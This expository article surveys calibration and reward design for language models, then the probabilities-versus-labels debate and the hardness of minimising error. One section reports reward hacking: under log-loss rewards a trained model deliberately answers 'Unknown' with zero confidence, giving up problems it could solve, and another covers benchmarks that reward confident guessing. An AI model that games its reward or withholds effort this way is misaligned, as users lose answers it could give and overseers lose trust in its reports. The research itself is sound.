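Language models don't usually apply the argmax rule. They sample, which means that they give each answer at random with its predicted probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model's probabilities are exactly these. The argmax rule always gives the first answer and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the Bayes error. A model that samples gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so its error rate is

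0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

Sampling an answer from the true probabilities ηᵢ gives an error rate of one minus the sum of their squares, for any number of answers. With two answers this is 2η(1 − η), which is never more than twice the Bayes error. The extra 12 points of error in the example come from the rule that turns the probabilities into a label, since the probabilities themselves are perfect.

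Developers often sharpen the probabilities before sampling, using the same formula as temperature scaling. With β = 2, the model gives the first answer 84% of the time and the error rate falls to 36%. Finding the most probable answer directly is harder when the model reasons in writing first, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer and their probabilities have to be added up. A common substitute is to sample several times and take a majority vote. With 15 samples in the example, the vote picks the better answer about 95% of the time and the error rate is 32%, but this takes 15 times as much computation.

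### Why the reward pushes all the probability onto one answer

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the sum of pᵢηᵢ over all answers. In the example, with p for the first answer, it is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is a straight line, so raising p always pays until p reaches 1. Log loss has its minimum at p = 0.7.

| Probability of giving the first answer | Error rate when sampling | Expected log loss |
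|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 42% | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 34% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 30.4% | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 30% | infinite |

The reward trains the model to always give the most probable answer, as the argmax rule does. Once it does, it gives that answer with probability 1, whether the answer is right 70% or 99% of the time.

Rewarding a language model only for correctness gives it no incentive to keep any probability on a response that is less likely to be right than another. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that training on this reward to its optimum puts all the probability on a single response. That is slightly too strong, since a model that splits its probability between two right responses earns just as much. The researchers add that such extreme probabilities tend to carry over to similar questions, where the same response may be wrong.

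They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a popular algorithm called GRPO. For each training problem, GRPO samples a group of responses (eight here) and makes those with an above-average reward more probable. During training, the average probability the model gave to its own responses rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

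Whether calibration became worse depends on the measure. The expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy had more room to rise than confidence did. A second measure, which includes only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, because the confidence and the calibration error were probably not measured on the same responses. If a model had a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%, the reported accuracy on problems from a 2024 contest, its calibration error on them would be at least 0.55, but Ma and colleagues report 0.37.

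### Rewarding the stated confidence as well

A model can express confidence through the probability it gives to its own words or through a number it writes after its answer, such as 70%. The two can differ, so the model in the example could always give the better answer and write 70% after it. It would then have both the lowest possible error rate and calibrated probabilities. However, a reward for correctness alone does not depend on whether the written number is accurate.

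Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such a reason. If q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

a − (q − a)²

The second term is the Brier score, subtracted because a low score is good. If the answer is right with probability η, the expected reward is

η − (q − η)² − η(1 − η) = η² − (q − η)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals η, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then η², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

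They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller and older model, on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they left out one or both of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
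|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error and the Brier score both equal the error rate of 37%, as they do when a model gives 100% confidence to every answer. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost removes the calibration error and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. After training on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 without the Brier score and 0.10 with it, while accuracy was 72.9% without it and 72.7% with it.

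The method in the third row is a strong alternative. It leaves the answering model alone and trains a second model of the same size to predict whether each answer is right, so accuracy can't fall, but it requires training and running two large models. Prompting the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that when the model gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 1.

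### When giving a wrong answer on purpose pays

Log loss is strictly proper too, so one might expect it to work as well as the Brier score. It doesn't. Suppose a model's best answer to a hard question has a 20% chance of being right. If it answers honestly and states 20%, its expected reward with the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. With log loss in its place, the expected reward is

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.30

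If its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model can do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence close to zero. That response scores almost exactly 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that reports honestly and is right with probability c expects

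V(c) = c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c)

The flaw is absent if V never falls as c rises, so that a better answer never earns less. For a proper reward, the slope of V is f(c) − g(c), because a tiny change to an honest report doesn't change the expected reward. A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises, so checking this for c close to zero is enough. Tan and colleagues prove that smooth rewards without the flaw are exactly those that are proper and pass this check.

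The log-loss reward fails badly because a wrong answer can earn more than a right one given with the same confidence. At 1% confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.01 = −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01. If the reward instead subtracts k times the Brier score, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. This reward is safe only if k is at most 1, so Damani and colleagues gave the Brier score the largest safe weight. Log loss is unsafe at any weight if the model can state confidences arbitrarily close to zero, but a small weight is safe if its confidence has a minimum above zero. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, that minimum is 1/203.

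Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on some of their test questions. The first column gives a threshold. When the model's chance of being right is below it, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward.

| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
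|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness and 2 × Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log loss | about 1% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| Correctness and log loss | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

When the Brier score had twice the weight in the reward, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, because more of the hard questions fall below the threshold where giving up earns more reward than trying. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model gave up altogether, and near the end of training a typical response was "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a response is honest, and some users would prefer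 it to a guess, but few would want it from a model that could have solved 39% of the problems.

The results on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, show that training doesn't always lead a model to exploit the loophole. They may also mean that the model gave up mainly on problems it would have got wrong anyway. A reward without the flaw doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one such reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, reached only 22.6% on the medium DeepMath problems.

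### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Damani and colleagues show that accuracy and calibration are compatible at the optimum, but Ma and colleagues argue that they conflict during training. If a model is overconfident on a question but tends to be more confident when it is right, making it right more often also makes it more confident on average, while fixing its overconfidence requires making it less confident. Ma and colleagues prove that, in this case, the direction of training that raises accuracy points partly against the direction that lowers calibration error.

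The proof's weakness is that it treats the model's accuracy as fixed when calculating how to improve calibration. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts at a question, and states 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If training raises the accuracy to 50%, the average confidence rises to 0.90, as the proof implies, but the gap shrinks to 0.40 because accuracy rises more than confidence does.

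Their experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. They trained Qwen3-8B with either the combined reward of Damani and colleagues or the correctness reward alone, and made the model state its confidence in both cases. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, accuracy was 32.8% with the combined reward and 40.0% with the correctness reward. On the 2025 contest it was 24.1% and 28.3%. Each year has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain. The combined reward gave higher accuracy on the three easier sets, and the averages over all five sets were 56.5% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the correctness reward.

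Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the two parts of a response separately. The correctness reward applies only to the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward applies only to the stated confidence. They compare this confidence with a mixture of the response's own correctness and the share of right answers in its group, which varies less between responses than correctness alone. The calibration error fell to 0.128, while average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with the ordinary correctness reward.

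In September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues) reported gains in both accuracy and calibration. It points out that when a model writes its confidence as text, sampling adds noise to the number, and in practice the model uses only a few different values. The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and takes the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence. This number varies continuously, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error directly. CREDO also gives more weight in training to the responses whose outcomes were most surprising given the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

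| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 68.2% | 0.159 |
| Ma and colleagues' separate rewards | 72.2% | 0.217 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 |

The first three rows are averages of three training runs and the last is a single run, but the gap in accuracy is several times the variation between runs. Most of the gain seems to come from learning more from surprises. When Fan and colleagues switched this off, accuracy fell to 72.1%, about the same as with separate rewards. In their tests, separate rewards did not improve calibration over the correctness reward, although they had in the original tests.

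These results make it unlikely that accurate answers and accurate confidence must conflict. Combining both aims in one reward lowered accuracy by 2.4 points here and by about one point or less on average in the other two comparisons. The methods that train confidence separately avoided this loss.

### Calibrated text and false statements

Models also confidently state falsehoods, which are often called hallucinations and usually attributed to errors in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every training text were true.

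Their argument turns text generation into a two-class problem. Mix true texts from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model to tell them apart. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false texts. If V is the number of possible valid texts, then

share of false texts generated ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

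Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own texts and the share of training texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. It is a weak measure of calibration. Minimising log loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

If the training data never mention a person, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the model classifies all of them as false, including the right one. Its classification error is therefore 1/2, and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that samples a date is indeed wrong 364 times out of 365.

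A model that always answers "I don't know" would avoid the false statement. But if the training texts almost always give a date, its distribution is very different from the data's, so δ is close to 1 and the log loss is high. "Calibrated" here refers to how often the model produces each kind of text. The theorem doesn't prevent a model from stating its confidence honestly or from learning to decline in later training.

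Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such errors should be. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because each appears many times in the training data.

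### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Under accuracy scoring, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

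They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it makes almost four times as many false statements. When told to make a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The original difference in accuracy therefore reflected o4-mini's greater willingness to guess rather than greater knowledge.

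The remedy they favour is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t). If a guess is right with probability η, its expected score is

η − (1 − η) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when η is above t. It is a cost-based threshold like the ones in the section on proper losses, with "don't answer" as the alternative. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues' addition is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can adjust to it.

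Tan and colleagues connect this to the rewards above. Suppose a model takes such a test at every threshold t and answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Adding up its scores with non-negative weights w(t) gives a reward without the flaw, and every reward without the flaw has this form, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

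To test whether stating the rule matters, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method for reducing false statements on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer, or picks the better of the two if the instructions forbid declining.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
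|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Each arrow leads from a model's score without the method to its score with it. On an ordinary accuracy test, the method lowers every model's score, which gives developers who want a high ranking a reason not to adopt it. When the rule is stated, the method raises every score. The small gains in accuracy come from choosing between two answers, so they don't show that declining to answer improves accuracy. Even an unstated penalty would have favoured the method. Under such a penalty, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

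With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, although the instructions stated how sure they needed to be. They were overconfident, since they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model must also judge how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports guessing separately from accuracy. The overall score on its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge penalises wrong answers, and the test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. For example, a model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked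 GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on this test, after Claude Fable 5.2. *All evaluations*, an Artificial Analysis results page from before those two models came out, showed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher overall score, 44 against 43.

A low rate by itself doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A wrong guess also isn't always a mistake in judgement. A well-calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 70% sure will still get up to 30% of its answers wrong.

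### When any of several attempts may succeed

So far the model has had one attempt at each question, but it can have many when a program can recognise a right answer. A proof checker can test a thousand attempted proofs and keep one that works, and unit tests can do the same for code. The measure is then pass@N, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N independent attempts.

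This changes the best probabilities. In the example with answers that are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)^N) + 0.3 × (1 − p^N)

where p is again the probability of giving the first answer. For N above 1, the best p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/(N − 1))

| Attempts | Best p | Chance of success | Chance of success if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
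| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 89% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 99.9% | 70% |

A model trained to put everything on one answer gains nothing from further attempts. With two attempts and two possible answers, the true probabilities happen to be the best ones for sampling. With more attempts, the model should spread its guesses even more evenly. (With only two candidates one would simply try both, but most problems have too many possible answers to list.)

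Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that cross-entropy training can cause the same difficulty. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model, to answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, using 12,000 problems for training and 500 others for testing.

| Epoch | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
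|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With longer training, the model did better when given one attempt but much worse when given many. The cause is the overconfidence from repeated training described in the previous section. On new problems, the model assigns high probability to answers that are mostly wrong, so it repeats the same wrong answer across attempts.

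The ranking of two models can reverse when they get more attempts at each problem. On a test with two problems, suppose the first model answers one correctly with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. It solves half the test however many attempts it gets. The second model answers each problem correctly with probability 0.1. On average, it solves only 10% of the test with one attempt at each problem, but it overtakes the first model with seven attempts and reaches 99% with 44.

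Chen and colleagues therefore replace the log loss of the right answer, −ln p, with

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

which is the log loss of finding it at least once in N attempts. The new loss has the same gradient as log loss, multiplied by a factor that depends on p. For N = 256, the factor is about 0.88 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is 0.05. The model thus stops raising the probability of an answer that it will almost certainly find anyway, and training concentrates on harder problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, a version of this loss for N = 64 raised success within 64 attempts from 60.9% to 64.3% after five epochs. It also lowered success with one attempt from 9.9% to 7.8%. No single N was best for every number of attempts.

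Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning and to other ways of combining attempts. They first confirmed the effect on another open model, Mistral-7B. Training the model to succeed within 64 attempts raised its success rate over 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered its success rate on a single attempt from 15.8% to 13.5%.

The right answer wins a majority vote if it gets more votes than any other answer. A probability of 0.35 is likely to be enough if the most likely wrong answer has 0.10, so raising it towards 1 helps little. Ousherovitch and Tewari's loss for majority voting gives the most weight to problems on which the vote is close. Training for a vote among 16 answers raised the accuracy of that vote from 23.6% to 25.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so this gain is less certain than the gain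 for 64 attempts.

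## Is it better to aim for good probabilities or directly for few errors?

Someone who needs only labels has no direct use for accurate probabilities, and may wonder why a model should be trained or judged on them. Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, is the best-known advocate of training models to predict labels directly. The biostatistician Frank Harrell thinks most people who ask for labels should ask for probabilities instead.

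### Vapnik's advice

In 1995 Vapnik advised against solving a harder, more general problem as a step towards an easier one. Cherkassky (2007) calls this the "keep-it-direct principle". Estimating η is the more general problem, because labels can be derived from probabilities but not the reverse. In *Crucial questions of theory*, Vapnik contrasts classical statistics, where the goal is to identify the unknown function, with his own theory, where the goal is only to imitate it. An imitation can differ greatly from the original and still predict almost as well.

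Suppose η = 0.8 at some x, and 25 training cases have exactly these features. The majority class among them has a more than 99.9% chance of being the Bayes label. But the share of class 1 among them estimates η with a standard error of 0.08, and reducing that to 0.01 would take 1,600 cases. If η were 0.51, we would need about 10,000 cases to be 98% sure of the label, but a wrong label would add only 2 percentage points to the probability of error at x.

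Vapnik (2020) also points out that estimating a conditional probability is an ill-posed problem, meaning very different solutions can fit almost equally well. Few training cases have exactly the same features, so we mostly learn averages of η over a neighbourhood. An η of 0.8 everywhere and an η that alternates rapidly between 0.7 and 0.9 have nearly the same averages, so telling them apart takes a lot of data, but the Bayes label is class 1 in both cases.

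This is a good reason not to insist on accurate probabilities when only the labels matter, but a weaker reason to avoid methods that estimate probabilities, because they also need only a rough estimate of η on the right side of 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov's comparison supports this, since the classifiers that estimate η first did not learn more slowly.

### What probabilities cost a support vector machine

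Estimating probabilities can make a support vector machine less sparse, and therefore slower to use. The classifier scores a new case by adding up its similarities to the training cases, each multiplied by a weight. Many weights are usually zero, and the cases with non-zero weights are the support vectors. A sparse solution has few support vectors, so the classifier needs fewer comparisons to score each new case.

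Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, prove that sparseness and probability estimates pull against each other. They compare the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), with its square and with mixtures of the two. Unlike the ordinary hinge loss, the squared version reveals η everywhere when minimised. One mixture is

φ(s) = (1/3) × max(0, 1 − s)² + (2/3) × max(0, 1 − s)

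For η between 1/4 and 3/4, the best score under this loss is 4η − 2, so we can recover η from it. For η from 3/4 to 1, the best score is always 1, so we can tell only that η is at least 3/4. The table gives the share of training cases that become support vectors when the training set is very large.

| η | Hinge loss | Mixture | Squared hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 4% | 8% | 100% |
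| 0.10 or 0.90 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a loss lets us recognise when η is 0.05, every case with η between 0.05 and 0.95 becomes a support vector. Giving up the estimates in the middle of that range would not restore any sparseness. To do that, we have to narrow the range from both ends, as the mixture does.

This takes more computing time and memory but doesn't add errors. The extra computation matters when a support vector machine has to label many cases quickly. A neural network doesn't have this problem because it doesn't store its training cases in this way.

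### Why training rarely minimises the error rate itself

The error rate has no useful gradient, so even support vector machines minimise a surrogate instead of searching for the classifier with the fewest training errors, which would be the obvious way to follow Vapnik's advice.

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is hard even for methods that don't need a gradient. The problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

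Finding a nearly optimal line is hard too. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) review the earlier results in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Amaldi and Kann proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee even 261/262 of the largest possible number of right labels, and later researchers lowered the fraction to 415/418, then 84/85, and finally to anything above 1/2. Feldman and colleagues prove a stronger result. Even if a very simple rule, such as "class 1 if features 3 and 8 are present and feature 5 is absent", fits 99% of the cases, it is NP-hard to find any linear classifier that gets 51% of them right. Giving every case the more common label gets at least 50% right.

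These results concern the worst possible data. If some line labels every case correctly, finding one is easy. Feldman and colleagues also note that efficient algorithms can learn linear classifiers when the only noise is randomly flipped labels, the same kind of noise that made convex losses fail in Long and Servedio's example.

The NP-hardness results also cover only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) stresses that no such result is known for algorithms that may return any kind of classifier. According to *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022), if certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard, no efficient algorithm, whatever kind of classifier it returns, can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 1/2, even when the best linear classifier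 makes very few errors.

Some other hardness results have lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and so did Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

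*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) has results of both kinds. The paper gives an algorithm that finds a line whose error rate is at most slightly above 1.01 times the share of cases that the best line fails to classify correctly with a margin of M. Its running time grows roughly like 2^(1/M²). The paper's proof that no algorithm of this type can be much faster assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer establishes anything. The paper also ruled out polynomial-time algorithms that come within any constant factor of the best line, and this result still stands because it assumed only that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently.

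*On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) derived limits on how fast kernel methods (the family that includes support vector machines) and neural networks can be trained. It assumed a stronger form of the hypothesis, which has also been refuted. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that refuting the hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. The new algorithm for 3-SAT also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. A faster way to find good lines may exist, but nobody has obtained one from the refutation.

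Some direct methods have guarantees, but they may run slowly or need strong assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, give one that comes within ε of the lowest error rate for any distribution of the data. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in (L/ε)^L, where L is one divided by the margin. With ε = 0.01, (L/ε)^L is 40,000 for a margin of 1/2 and 10³⁰ for a margin of 1/10. Ben-David and colleagues mention faster algorithms that need strong assumptions, for example that η rises steadily with some weighted sum of the features.

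The computational argument therefore explains why people minimise a surrogate, but it isn't a reason to choose one that estimates probabilities. The hinge loss doesn't estimate them, and it is just as easy to minimise as log loss. Neither loss is a safe substitute for counting errors in a restricted family of classifiers, as the line that mislabelled 90% of the cases showed.

### Harrell's case for probabilities

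Harrell's main objection to labels, in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), is that a classifier combines a prediction with a decision, and so takes the decision away from the person who knows how bad each mistake would be. People who are told there is a 30% chance of rain can decide for themselves whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of just "rain" makes that decision for them, as if everyone minded carrying one equally.

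Harrell argues that doctors often have options besides treating or not treating, such as ordering another test or starting with a low dose. He is answering a common objection from doctors, that they need a yes or no because they must treat or not treat in the end. If a patient with a 10% chance of disease goes untreated, the chance that this is a mistake is 10%. A patient with a 40% chance might get a biopsy instead. Labeling both patients "healthy" would hide this difference.

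Labels also depend on how common each class is. Harrell imagines a sample of 1,000 diseased and 1,000,000 healthy people, in which calling everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time. Some practitioners respond by discarding healthy cases until the classes are equal in size, but the resulting classifier doesn't fit the original population. If they keep a random 1,000 of the healthy people, a predicted probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the reduced sample but 9 to 1,000 in the full one, or a probability of about 0.9%. Changing only the constant term of a logistic regression corrects for this, but a label without a probability can't be corrected.

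Harrell's other objection is that accuracy can reward a worse model. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, he simulates 400 people, 57% of whom experience some event. The true log-odds of the event are

0.04 × (age − 50) + 0.75 for men
0.04 × (age − 50) for women

so at age 40 a man has a 59% chance and a woman 40%. Harrell fits logistic regressions with age alone, sex alone, both, and neither. A likelihood test and a measure of ranking quality both identify age and sex as important. Yet accuracy is highest for the model that leaves out sex. A model that ignores both and always predicts the event has an accuracy of 57.3%, only slightly below that of the model with sex alone.

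Chance must play a part in this result, because in the whole population the best labels that use age and sex can't be worse than the best labels that use age alone. With 400 people, an accuracy of around 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so small differences between models mean little. The example is good evidence that accuracy is too insensitive for choosing predictors in a sample of this size, but it doesn't show that choosing by accuracy would still lead to the wrong model with unlimited data.

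Harrell accepts classifiers for some problems, such as recognising printed letters, where repeated attempts nearly always give the same answer and each letter has one right label. When η is always below 0.01 or above 0.99, every threshold between those values gives the same labels, so people with very different priorities can all use them. Much of his disagreement with Vapnik comes from a difference in subject matter. Support vector machines had early successes with handwritten digits, while Harrell works on medical outcomes, where two patients with identical features often fare differently.

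### Which thresholds should count?

Flores and colleagues agree with Harrell that people should decide how much each kind of error matters, and their survey shows that evaluations rarely allow for these differences. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, it appeared in 33.6%, while 78.8% reported the AUC. A language model did the counting and the researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

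The AUC is the chance that a random case of class 1 gets a higher predicted probability than a random case of class 0. It doesn't require a threshold, but it ignores calibration. Hand showed that, for a calibrated model, the AUC also amounts to an average of the loss from wrong decisions over thresholds, where the thresholds are the model's own predictions. A model that often predicts 0.1 is therefore judged largely at thresholds near 0.1. Flores and colleagues object that how often a model predicts 0.1 has nothing to do with how bad it is to miss a cancer.

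The weights in a proper loss don't depend on the model. Flores and colleagues' restricted Brier score covers only thresholds that someone might use. For criminal convictions, they cite Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This implies a threshold of 10/11, or 0.91. Benjamin Franklin's ratio of 100 to 1 implies 0.99, and the median answer from American law students surveyed about burglary was 5 to 1, which implies 0.83. Averaging from 0.83 to 0.99 covers all three views, while accuracy uses 0.5, which is too low under any of them.

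Supporters of decision curves, a method common in clinical research, had already criticised the Brier score for including irrelevant thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, where

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t)

and both shares are of all cases. Take the doctor with a threshold of 5% and a thousand patients, 100 of them infected. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × (1/19) = 0.053. This is as good as finding 53 infected patients without treating anyone unnecessarily.

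Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness. Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 simulation, in which 20% of patients have a disease and a biopsy is reasonable at thresholds between 5% and 20%. The table compares two yes-or-no tests from that simulation. The figures match a sensitive test that finds 95% of patients with the disease but also flags half of those without it, and a specific test that finds half of patients with the disease and flags 5% of those without it.

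| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 41% | 14% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 5% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score for thresholds of 5% to 20% | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The ordinary Brier score strongly favours the specific test, which is the worse one at almost every relevant threshold. Restricting the Brier score to the relevant range reverses the ranking. Assel and colleagues were therefore right about the ordinary score, but their objection doesn't apply to the restricted one. (Elsewhere in the same simulation, a model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, although both rank patients equally well. Chance or a mislabelled row may explain this, so those rows are poor evidence for either side.)

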